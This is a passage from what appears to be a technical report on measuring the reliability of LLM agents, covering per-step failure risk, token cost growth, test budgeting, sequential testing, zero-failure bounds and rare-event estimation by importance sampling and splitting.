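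| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

One likely reason is that how long a task takes people poorly predicts how many steps an agent needs. In the pilot study, document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes needed 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. A half-life in human minutes measured on one kind of work would therefore poorly predict failure rates on the other.

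Khanal and colleagues' data don't support their general claim that reliability falls faster than constant risk would predict, which they illustrate with two examples. In the first, they assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes take four times as many steps as the shortest ones. At constant risk, Qwen3 30B's score of 75.8% on the shortest tasks should then fall to 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the model scored 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, they assume that tasks of 5 to 30 minutes take twice as many steps as the shortest ones, which gives a prediction of 28.6%, but the model scored 12.1%.

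If we apply the same rules to all ten models, six do worse than predicted on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, but eight do better than predicted on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. The step ratios are also assumed rather than measured. If tasks differ in difficulty, raising an average success rate to the fourth power gives too low a prediction, even when the risk within each task is constant. Pass^4 exceeds the fourth power of the average success rate for the same reason.

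The paper's other evidence is that a larger share of runs fail before completing a single subtask when the task is long. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The paper attributes this to errors that lead to further errors, but failures this early may equally mean that the long tasks were harder from the start. The experiment also stopped runs that used more than 120,000 input tokens or kept repeating the same call. The token limit would affect long tasks more, so some of the decline may come from the limit rather than from the agents' mistakes.

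### An experiment that could settle it

An assessor needs repeated runs on the same tasks at different lengths to find out whether short runs predict long ones. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs repeat the same tasks, but each task has only one length. An assessor could take a software repair that needs about 40 steps and create versions that end after 10 and 20 steps, each with its own check. If the risk per step is constant, the success rate at 20 steps will be the square of the rate at 10. Comparing the versions within each task before averaging across tasks prevents a mix of easy and hard tasks from looking like falling risk.

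The assessor should also record the step at which each run makes its first error that it never corrects. The risk at step 15, for example, is the number of runs whose first uncorrected error occurs there, divided by the number that reach it without one. A run that stops at a budget limit without such an error counts in the denominator only for the steps it reached. Counting it as a failure would falsely raise the estimated risk near the limit.

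*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) already applies this kind of survival analysis to agents. Its model of the risk for run i at step t is

ln(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + X_i · β

where X_i describes the experimental conditions and β their effects. Each step has its own baseline, α_t, so risk is constant over time if all the baselines are equal. But the event in that study is an agent's first "claim", which ends its part in an episode of up to 20 steps. The study therefore provides a method for measuring the risk of task failure, not an estimate of it.

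An automatic alarm for erratic behaviour can't replace a record of errors. Khanal and colleagues flagged a "meltdown" when an agent's choice of tools became disorderly. DeepSeek V3 triggered the alarm in 19% of runs on the longest tasks, typically around step 17, but still had one of the highest scores on those tasks.

To measure correction separately, the assessor could plant the same error, such as a wrong file name, in a random half of the runs and record how often and how quickly the agent fixes it. Planting it at step 5 in some runs and at step 30 in others would show whether correction gets better or worse as a run goes on. It is harder to identify the step at which a natural error occurred. If an agent chooses a bad plan at step 3 and makes the fatal edit at step 12, reviewers may disagree about which was the first uncorrected error, and their answer affects the estimated risk at both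 steps.

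## How cost and variance grow with step count, and how to set a budget

Testing an agent on long tasks is expensive because the cost of a run usually grows faster than its number of steps. At every step, the agent's software resends the instructions and the whole history of the run to the language model, and the provider charges for all of it again. The number of runs an assessor needs can also rise or fall as tasks get longer.

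### The cost of one run

Suppose the fixed instructions contain s tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history, counting both the model's output and the tool's result. Step t then reads s + a(t − 1) tokens, and a run of T steps reads

sT + aT(T − 1)/2

With s at 5,000 and a at 1,000, an agent reads 290,000 tokens in a 20-step run and 5.45 million in a 100-step run, which is about 19 times as many tokens for five times as many steps. The formula applies to agents that keep their whole history, like those Bjarnason and colleagues tested. Their 60,000 runs averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls.

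Average token use per run depends on the average of T², where T is the number of steps in a run. The average of T² equals the square of the average step count plus the variance, so the average step count alone isn't enough to predict token use. If half the runs take 20 steps and half take 180, the average is 100 steps, but the average token use is 8.65 million. An assessor who budgets 5.45 million tokens per run, the amount a 100-step run uses, will use up the budget with more than a third of the runs still to do.

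Providers also charge for the tokens the model writes, usually at a higher price, but the number of output tokens grows only in proportion to the number of steps. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* is a factorial study that varied several agent settings in combination. In one of its tasks, the largest open model read 39 tokens for every token it wrote, so output made up only 13% of the cost even though each output token cost six times as much as an input token.

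### Caching and trimming

Prefix caching makes rereading cheaper, because providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have already processed it. Each token in the history then costs full price once and a reduced price afterwards. Scaffolds can also trim the history, for example by keeping only the latest 40,000 tokens.

The table assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and that storing it costs nothing extra. All figures are in millions of tokens at full price:

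| | 20 steps | 100 steps | 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, no cache | 0.29 | 5.45 | 17.01 |
| Whole history, with cache | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.87 |
| Latest 40,000 tokens, no cache | 0.29 | 3.68 | 7.28 |
| Latest 40,000 tokens, with cache | 0.05 | 2.53 | 5.77 |

Caching makes the 100-step run 88% cheaper, but the cost of a long run still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With trimming, the cost grows linearly once the history reaches its limit. Trimming undermines caching if the scaffold drops a little text at every step, because the start of the history keeps changing and the provider can reuse only the fixed instructions. In this example, trimming quadruples the cost of a 100-step run with caching. Dropping a large block occasionally would preserve more of the cache.

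Trimming the history can also change the failure rate, since the agent may lose an order number it needs later. An assessor should therefore treat an agent with trimming as a different version from one without it. Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of trimming on run-to-run variation to future work.

The saving from caching depends on the model's provider and the scaffold. In the factorial study, 2,880 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 would have cost $1,040 at list prices, but Anthropic billed about $384. The saving ranged from 59% to 66% across tasks. Since caching doesn't reduce the price of output, the cost of input must have fallen by 71% to 77%.

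Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka projected that the same programming job would cost $0.08 a run with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, using the same model endpoint. Most of the gap came from differences in how much of the input the endpoint served from its cache. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Lawrence, which ran 12 scaffold configurations through one gateway. Claude Code got almost none of its input from the cache, while the others got 56% to 85%. An assessor should therefore estimate the cost of a run from the bill for a small pilot that uses the same scaffold and provider as the full test.

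### What runs have cost

The factorial study gave agents four scientific tasks, three of which required them to find and operate a specialised model from a published paper. Average costs for the three open models, estimated from token counts at list prices, were:

| Task | Steps per run | Minutes per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify promoter regions in DNA | 20 | 4.6 | $0.12 |
| Answer astronomy questions | 21 | 3.1 | $0.11 |
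| Estimate the redshift of galaxies | 33 | 5.7 | $0.28 |
| Predict how RNA folds | 41 | 7.9 | $0.42 |

RNA runs took about twice as many steps as DNA runs and cost 3.7 times as much, which is close to what the formula predicts. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is only a rough check. Step counts are a poor way to compare costs between models. On the three tasks that needed a specialised model, Claude Sonnet 5 took 13.5 steps on average and the largest open model took 24.7, but Sonnet cost more at list prices ($0.41 against $0.32).

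*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, 100 runs of each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The paper gives no measurements to support this range, and its own 7,605 trials cost $227, about three cents each.

There is less evidence about how much costs vary between runs. In Bhardwaj's trials, the standard deviation of the token count ranged from 19% of the mean for Llama 4 Maverick to 62% for Mistral Large 3. Those trials were very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens. Costs could vary much more in long runs, since an agent that takes twice as many steps can use four times as many tokens.

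Token prices also leave out tools and grading. Agents in the factorial study had a graphics processor to themselves, and tools took more than half the time of a typical run. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, it adds about $0.40 to the average RNA run, nearly as much as the tokens cost. Grading costs almost nothing if a program compares two databases, but $10 if an expert paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on it. In the rest of this section, the cost of a run includes tokens, tools and grading.

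### How many runs an estimate needs

An assessor can use the variance of cost to decide how much money to keep in reserve. If half the runs take 20 steps and half take 180, the standard deviation of token use is 8.36 million per run, nearly as large as the mean. A test of 100 runs will use 865 million tokens on average, and the assessor needs about a billion to be 95% sure of finishing.

The variance of the outcome determines how many runs the assessor needs. If a run fails with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. For an agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step, the variance peaks on tasks of about 69 steps, where half the runs fail. On longer tasks, the outcome varies less because most runs fail.

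Whether long runs make estimation easier depends on the kind of precision the assessor wants. To estimate the success rate S with a standard error of 20% of its own value, they need

n = (1 − S) / (0.2² · S)

independent runs. To estimate it with a standard error of 5 percentage points, they need q(1 − q)/0.05². The table shows both for a 1% risk at every step. The token counts assume no caching and that every run takes all its steps, even if the agent has already made a fatal mistake:

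| Steps | Success rate | Runs for 20% relative error | Tokens for those runs | Runs for 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 17 | 25 million | 96 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 44 | 240 million | 93 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 162 | 3.4 billion | 47 |
| 400 | 1.8% | 1,368 | 112 billion | 8 |

Eight runs of 400 steps would probably all fail, which would show that the agent is bad at these tasks but not whether it succeeds 1% or 3% of the time. A developer who wants to know if a change has doubled such a low success rate therefore needs a very large budget. Stopping each run at its first fatal error would cut the average length of these runs from 400 steps to 98, but this requires an oracle that detects such errors immediately.

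When failures are rare, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the assessor sees. A relative standard error of 20% requires about 25. If the risk is 0.01% per step, the assessor needs about 250,000 steps to see that many, whether those steps are split into 25,000 runs of 10 or 2,500 runs of 100. But the 100-step runs use 5.7 times as many tokens in total because their histories are longer.

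Short runs cost less, but they can replace long ones only if the risk of failure is the same at step 90 as at step 9, and the evidence for constant risk is weak. An assessor who wants a failure rate for 100-step tasks should budget for at least some 100-step runs.

### Dividing the budget between tasks and repeats

An assessor with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating each one more often. Suppose setting up a task costs c and each run costs r, so n tasks with k runs each cost n(c + kr). For a claim about new tasks, the variance of the estimated failure rate is (B + W/k)/n, where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance within them. For a given budget, the variance is smallest when the product

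(B + W/k)(c + kr)

is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = √((c/r) · (W/B))

More repeats make sense when tasks are expensive to set up, runs are cheap, and results vary a lot between runs of the same task. Take B at 0.15 and W at 0.06, as in the earlier example of 50 tasks, with $40 to set up a task and $2 for a run. The formula gives k = √(20 × 0.4), or about 2.8. With a budget of $4,600, the choices compare as follows:

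| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 100 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 76 | 4.5 points |

The differences are small, so a rough value of k is good enough. If each run cost $20, the formula would give 0.9, and the assessor should run each task once. The same is true if the tasks are real customer requests that cost almost nothing to prepare. So when long runs are expensive, the assessor should usually repeat each task fewer times. If the claim is only about the tasks in the test, B drops out, and the assessor can repeat those tasks as often as the budget allows.

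A similar rule divides runs between groups of tasks. If group g makes up a share w of the operational profile, its outcomes have standard deviation σ, and each fresh task costs c in total, the number of tasks in the group should be proportional to

wσ / √c

Suppose 80% of a shop's requests are simple refunds, which fail 1% of the time and cost $0.25 each to test. The other 20% are disputes, which fail 40% of the time and cost $1 each. Under the rule, the assessor tests about 1.6 refunds for every dispute, compared with four in actual use. A $500 budget covers about 578 refunds and 356 disputes, for a standard error of 0.62 percentage points. Spending the same amount on tests in the proportions found in actual use would give a standard error of 0.67 points. The assessor must combine the two failure rates using weights of 80% and 20%, because disputes make up a larger share of the test than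 of actual use.

If a pilot finds no failures among refund tasks, their estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns them no further runs, even though they may still fail sometimes. An assessor should set a minimum number of runs for every group, especially where failures would do serious harm.

### Step limits and unfinished runs

An assessor can control costs by stopping every run after a set number of steps, but this changes what the test measures. Without a limit, the invented agent with "plan" and "act" states eventually fails in 44.8% of runs. With a limit of 30 steps, 40.6% of runs fail, 49.9% succeed and 9.5% are unfinished.

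If the agent has the same limit when customers use it, the unfinished runs are failures and the failure rate is 50.1%. If it has no limit in real use, the test shows only that the failure rate is between 40.6% and 50.1%. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives the correct no-limit rate here, 44.8%, because a run has the same chance of success every time it returns to "plan". Long real runs may well be on harder tasks, and leaving them out would then understate the failure rate.

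Stopping the whole test when the money runs out can cause a larger error. Suppose half of an agent's runs take 20 steps and fail 5% of the time, while the other half take 180 steps and fail 50% of the time. The overall failure rate is 27.5%. If an assessor starts 100 runs together and the money runs out when the long ones are half finished, only the short ones will have results, so the estimated failure rate will be about 5%.

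Making the runs one after another is safer. If the assessor drops the run that the budget cuts short, the failure rate among finished runs is right on average, provided that the budget can cover at least one run of any length. But pooling the runs from several such tests biases the estimate again. With a budget of 20 million tokens a day, a typical day's test completes one long run and about two short ones before a second long run uses up the budget. Over many days, the pooled failure rate would be about 20%, because days with many short runs contribute more results. Averaging the daily rates instead would give 27.5%.

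The simplest remedy is to choose the tasks and the number of runs in advance, and to start a run only if there is enough money left for it to reach its step limit.

### Giving agents more time

The factorial study shows how hard it can be to interpret results when some runs don't finish. Its main experiments combined three time limits (5, 10 and 20 minutes) with three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 and different levels of information, reasoning and self-checking. The researchers ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each of the four tasks, for 8,640 runs in all. In 19.3% of runs, the agent ran out of time before submitting an answer.

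The study gives no score to unfinished runs. It also reports how many finished runs did no better than a trivial answer, after allowing for noise. Treating both kinds of run as failures changes the picture:

| Task | Ran out of time | Failed, among finished runs | Failed, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 10.7% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Redshift | 23.7% | 53.8% | 65% |
| RNA | 38.3% | 8.7% | 44% |

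These rates average over all the combinations, including some that no sensible user would choose, but they show how much the treatment of unfinished runs matters. The 44% is the relevant rate for someone who needs an RNA prediction within the time limit.

More time raised the share of runs that finished, but it didn't always improve the average score. The score measures how much of the gap between the language model alone and the specialised model the agent closed, so 1 means that it matched the specialised model. The table shows how the average changed when the limit rose from 5 minutes to 20, with 95% intervals. The last column includes only combinations with at least one finished run under every time limit:

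| Model size | All finished runs | Same combinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.067 (−0.093 to −0.039) | −0.045 (−0.074 to −0.017) |
| Medium | −0.030 (−0.053 to −0.010) | −0.021 (−0.042 to +0.001) |
| Large | +0.025 (0.000 to +0.047) | +0.036 (+0.014 to +0.059) |

The small model's average score fell with longer time limits, at least partly because of which runs finished. With more time, some weak runs that would have timed out after 5 minutes submitted poor answers, which lowered the average. When the researchers required at least three finished runs under every limit, the small model's score barely changed (0.81 with the shortest limit and 0.82 with the longest).

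Extra time could still lower scores on a particular task. When estimating redshifts, agents given no information about the specialised model did worse with more time, apparently because they went further with a wrong approach. Agents that knew how to load and call the model improved with more time, and those with a full recipe got the same score under every time limit. Across the study, information affected the open models' scores more than time did, and agents given more information also cost less to run. A developer might therefore do better to improve an agent's instructions before paying for longer runs.

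For Claude Sonnet 5, however, the time limit mattered more than any other setting on all three tasks that needed a specialised model. The difference in results between its best and worst time limits was 1.6 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between identical runs, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 times for the largest open model. Sonnet took fewer steps per minute and spent more of its time running code. A time limit that is generous for one agent may therefore cut off many of another's runs, and a comparison under a single limit may not hold under a longer one.

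### Stopping early on purpose

Sequential testing is a sound way to stop early. The assessor chooses the stopping rule and calculates its error rates before the first run. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj applies to agents, compares two possible success rates after every run.

Suppose an agent is acceptable if it succeeds 90% of the time and unacceptable if it succeeds 80% of the time. The assessor will tolerate a 5% chance of rejecting the acceptable agent and a 10% chance of passing the unacceptable one. They start with a ratio of 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, and each failure by 0.2/0.1, or 2. The agent passes if the ratio falls to 0.105 (0.10/0.95) and is rejected if it reaches 18 (0.90/0.05). From the start, it would take 20 successes in a row to pass the agent or five failures in a row to reject it.

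A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 100 runs. The sequential test needs about 54 on average if the true success rate is either 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj gives 34 for the 80% case, but the paper's own formula gives 54. The average rises to about 80 when the true rate is roughly 85%, and a single test can need more runs than that.

The error rates hold only if the assessor follows the rule from the start. Someone who checks an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it shows a difference, will find a false difference about 14% of the time. The runs must also be independent, so 20 successes on one easy task are weak evidence about other tasks. If runs are done in parallel, the assessor should count results in the order the runs started. Otherwise, short runs will again have too much influence.

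A sequential test is also more useful for making a decision than for estimating a failure rate. In an extreme case, an assessor runs an agent until it first fails and estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is 5%, this estimate averages about 16%, because tests that stop early give very high estimates. Someone who wants both a decision and an interval needs a method that accounts for the stopping rule, or a separate test with a fixed number of runs.

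### AgentAssay's claimed savings

AgentAssay goes beyond the sequential test. It is a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, and Bhardwaj claims that it costs 5 to 20 times less than a test of fixed size with the same error rates. The claim comes from multiplying five assumed savings:

| Technique | Assumed share of the cost that remains |
|---|---|
| Comparing patterns of behaviour as well as pass rates | 40–80% |
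| Running fewer trials when behaviour is stable | 15–60% |
| Reusing stored runs | 20–50% |
| Testing partly on a cheaper model | 25–60% |
| Starting from the results of earlier tests | 60–90% |

The least favourable end of each range gives a roughly 8-fold saving, and values near the middle give about 43-fold. The range of 5 to 20 is therefore a judgement about these assumptions, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that the techniques interact in practice.

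Some of the techniques also weaken the error guarantees. For example, a test that starts from an earlier version's results keeps its error rates only if the two versions' success rates differ by at most half of the decline the test is meant to detect. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold after a serious decline, which is when the developer needs it.

Bhardwaj's main comparison used four models on online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The sequential test used 22 trials instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But every agent passed every trial, and an unbroken series of successes always reaches the stopping point after the same number of trials. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the test passes a perfect agent, but not how well it detects a worse one. Bhardwaj planned experiments with deliberate declines in performance but did not publish them with the paper.

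"Behavioural fingerprints" summarise each run by features such as tool use, length and errors. Although no pass rate had changed, comparing fingerprints detected changes in 86% of cases, while comparing pass rates detected none. A detected change in behaviour can be a useful reason to look more closely, but a developer who wants to know the failure rate would count many of these as false alarms.

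The full system appeared to save 100% of the cost because it used only stored runs. This can work for checking old runs against a new rule. But as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it can't show whether a new version fails more often, because no stored runs of that version exist yet.

It is also unclear how independent the results were. The comparison repeated each method 25 times on ten pairs of models and tasks. The 250 fixed-size tests alone would need 25,000 fresh trials, more than three times the study's total, so the repetitions must have reused trials. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the statistical methods assume independent trials and that the study includes no agents that take hundreds of steps. For long-running agents, the saving from the sequential test is well founded, but the further savings have not yet been shown.

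### A budget from pilot to final interval

Suppose a shop wants to know how often its agent fails to settle a customer's request. It will release the agent only if the upper end of a 95% interval for the failure rate is below 15%. The agent will be limited to 60 steps in real use, so the test uses the same limit and counts unfinished runs as failures.

The assessor begins with a pilot of 40 requests drawn from the operational profile and runs each one twice, with a full reset between runs. Both runs succeed on 33 requests, both fail on three, and the results differ on four. That makes 10 failures in 80 runs, or 12.5%. The formulas for repeated runs give W = 0.05 and B = 0.062.

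The pilot also shows what the test will cost. A run costs $1 on average, including tools and grading, with a standard deviation of $0.70. Preparing a request, with its starting records and correct ending, costs $9. The best number of runs per request is therefore

k = √((9/1) × (0.05/0.062)) ≈ 2.7

which the assessor rounds to three. To get an interval that extends about 4 points either side of the estimate, they need a standard error of about 2.04 points. The number of requests is then

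n = (0.062 + 0.05/3) / 0.0204² ≈ 188

A pilot of 40 requests gives only a rough estimate of B, so the assessor adds about a quarter and plans for 240 fresh requests. Each costs $9 to prepare and $3 to run three times, for an expected total of $2,880. If the three runs of a request tend to have similar costs, the total will vary more, with a standard deviation of up to about $33. A budget of $3,000 leaves enough room for that variation. The pilot cost another $440.

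The assessor completes all 720 runs in random order, spread over several days, without stopping early. The results are:

| Failures in three runs | Requests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 195 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 |

There are 79 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 11.0%. The observed failure rates of the 240 requests have a variance of 0.0665. Dividing this variance by 240 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.66 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 7.7% to 14.2%. The upper end is below 15%, so the shop can release this version of the agent for the mix of requests it tested.

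## Whether testing can show very low failure rates

The shop only had to show that its agent fails in fewer than 15% of runs. Some uses require far lower rates, because a failure does severe harm or because there are many runs. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that scale, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. A test of practical size will usually contain no failures this rare, so assessors have to work out how much they can conclude from a test with no failures.

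### The bound from a test without failures

An agent with failure probability p gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a clean record over 299 runs would occur less than 5% of the time. An assessor who sees one can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 1%. For any other limit p, the condition is

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

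When p is small, n is about 3/p, so each extra nine in the success rate requires ten times as many runs. The table prices a run at $0.42, the average token cost of the 41-step RNA runs in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. The last column adds $10 per run for expert grading.

| Failure probability below | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Token cost, no failures | With expert grading |
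|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | $126 | $3,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | $1,260 | $31,200 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | $12,600 | $312,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 474,385 | $126,000 | $3.1 million |

These numbers assume that each run uses a new task drawn from the operational profile, since repeating the same tasks gives a smaller effective sample size. They also assume that the oracle catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the assessor needs about twice as many runs.

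One failure in 2,995 runs raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The assessor could still claim 0.1% after 4,742 runs with a single failure, but only if they had planned that test from the start. If they instead plan 2,995 runs and extend the test to 4,742 only if one fails, an agent that fails exactly 0.1% of the time would pass 7.6% of such tests, not 5%.

A zero-failure test also rejects many agents that meet the requirement. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.0035%, or 1/28 of the limit.

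### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not establish the reliability of the most critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined systems such as flight controls. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A test running one copy of the software would need about 340,000 years without a failure to show that the software meets this target.

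Butler and Finelli also considered ways around this. Reliability growth models don't help much, because the rarest faults take too long to appear in the data. Separate teams could each write a version of the program, with the output decided by a vote among the versions' outputs. The predicted failure rate is extremely low if the versions fail independently, but confirming their independence at such low rates takes about as much testing as confirming the failure rate directly.

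Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a Bayesian argument. If an assessor starts with almost no knowledge of a system and sees it run without failure for some period, the chance that it will survive another period of the same length is only about one half. The same result holds for runs. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the chance that the next m runs all succeed after n successes is

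(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 2,995 runs without a failure, the chance of another 2,995 without one is 50%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that when the required failure rate is several orders of magnitude lower than testing can show, other evidence, such as good development practice, could not make up the difference.

Supporting a given failure-rate claim takes as many test runs for agents as for other systems, because the number doesn't depend on why a run fails. The doubts about voting also apply to agents. If three agents each fail in 1% of runs and fail independently, a majority vote fails in 0.03% of runs. But if all three fail on the same 0.2% of requests, the vote fails in at least 0.2% of runs. Only testing the whole system would show how often the agents fail together.

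Testing time is less of an obstacle for agents than it was for flight controls, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. The target failure rate is also usually much easier to demonstrate than one failure in a billion hours. But agents change more often, and a company that replaces its language model every few months has to finish the test and benefit from the result before the next replacement makes it out of date.

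### Starting from partial prior knowledge

An assessor often knows something about an agent before testing it, but not enough to justify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.01%", and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Zhao lists this method among the traditional ones that could suit language models, citing Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011).

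Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and suppose the assessor wants to claim that it is below a larger limit, b. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure probability is below b is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, 830 runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1%. Without prior knowledge, 2,995 are needed. If the assessor's prior confidence is only 50%, the number is about 3,270, so weak prior knowledge doesn't reduce the testing needed. At 95%, no runs are needed, because the assessor has already assumed the level of confidence that testing was meant to establish.

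The saving therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify θ. A long record with a nearly identical version might support 90%, but good benchmark scores would not. The method is also fragile, because "at most 0.01%" includes a failure probability of exactly zero, which a single failure disproves. In the least favourable case, one failure reduces the confidence to zero, so the assessor can restore it only by justifying a more detailed prior.

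Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use a set of priors in HIP-LLM, but only from a chosen family, while conservative Bayesian inference allows any prior that fits the partial statement.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the agent fail more often in testing and then corrects the estimate for the change. The assessor samples runs from an altered version of the agent, called the proposal, and weights each run by its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

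Suppose an agent that tidies files should delete one folder, but deletes the whole drive with a probability of 0.01%. Under the proposal distribution, the agent deletes the drive with a probability of 10%, so each of these failures has a weight of 0.01%/10%, or 0.001. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001/1,000, or 0.01%. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Direct testing would need about 1.1 million runs for the same precision.

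Estimates can mislead when the proposal makes one kind of failure too rare. Suppose the original agent also wipes the drive by running a faulty script, again with a probability of 0.01%, so the true failure rate is 0.02%. If the proposal runs the script only once in a million runs, 999 out of 1,000 tests will miss it and give an estimate of about 0.01%, half the true rate. The remaining test will include a run with a weight of 100, which raises its estimate to about 10% and brings the average across all the tests to the true rate.

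Long runs make the weights harder to control, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the weight typically varies by a factor of 1.4 over 50 tokens and by a factor of about 150 over 10,000 tokens.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model to serve as the proposal. The training rewarded the copy for making the event more likely and penalised it for departing from the original. They tested this on 319 rare events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of certain tokens in a short text. These events have no bearing on safety, but the researchers could calculate their true probabilities from the models' next-token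 probabilities and check the estimates against them.

The table shows results for GPT-2 Small. The sample counts are those needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column divides the computing cost of direct sampling by that of the new method, including training:

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from the proposal | Saving in computing cost |
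|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in a 50-token text (typical of ten events) | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| Three tokens in order, 10-token text | 0.0001% | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order, 10-token text | 0.0004% | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three common tokens in order, 10-token text | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |

The method is impressive for very rare events, but for common ones, training the proposal takes far more computation than direct sampling. The saving also shrinks when the event can happen in more ways, which is worrying because an agent can usually cause the same harm in many ways. The evidence for harmful outputs is more modest. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier method by Angell and colleagues that cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 for probabilities around 0.01%.

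### Splitting

Splitting leaves the agent unchanged and devotes more runs to situations close to failure. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer only if it opens the wrong account, then overlooks the mismatch, prepares the refund and confirms it. If each of these four events has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the failure probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

The assessor starts 1,000 runs and saves the roughly 100 that open the wrong account. They then start 1,000 new continuations from those saved states, keep the ones that overlook the mismatch, and repeat this for two more stages. The estimate is the product of the four observed proportions. If all saved states at a stage are equally likely to lead to failure, these 4,000 partial runs give a standard error of about 19% of the estimate. Direct testing would need about 278,000 complete runs to match that precision.

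Importance splitting works only if the assessor can recognise progress towards failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the levels are placed. Splitting does not help estimate the rate of failures that come from a single unlucky choice with no warning stages.

Liu and colleagues apply a version of splitting to text. They generate many partial responses, pause at checkpoints and group the responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They then copy the responses that seem more likely to end in it and drop some of the ordinary ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. For example, one response with a weight of 0.01 might become ten copies with weights of 0.001 each. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however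 the responses are grouped, so poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't introduce a systematic error. They form the groups using the model's internal activations, which users of a closed model can't see.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead apply splitting directly to the activations of models with one, two and four layers. They estimate the probability that a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, for probabilities from 10^−9 to 10^−5. Their method draws activations from a fitted approximation, so an error in the approximation biases the estimate. It beat the strongest competing method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the competing method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

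*SCARCE* (2026) studies a setting closer to how people use agents. It applies a form of splitting to policy violations in multi-turn conversations in which an adjustable share of users are adversaries. The method learns from data how close a conversation is to a violation, because nobody can write down a natural measure of this. But a conversation is much easier to copy and resume than a run that has changed files and databases.

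### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from queries that a test is too small to include. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model produces a certain harmful output. They then extrapolate from how this probability rises among the most dangerous queries.

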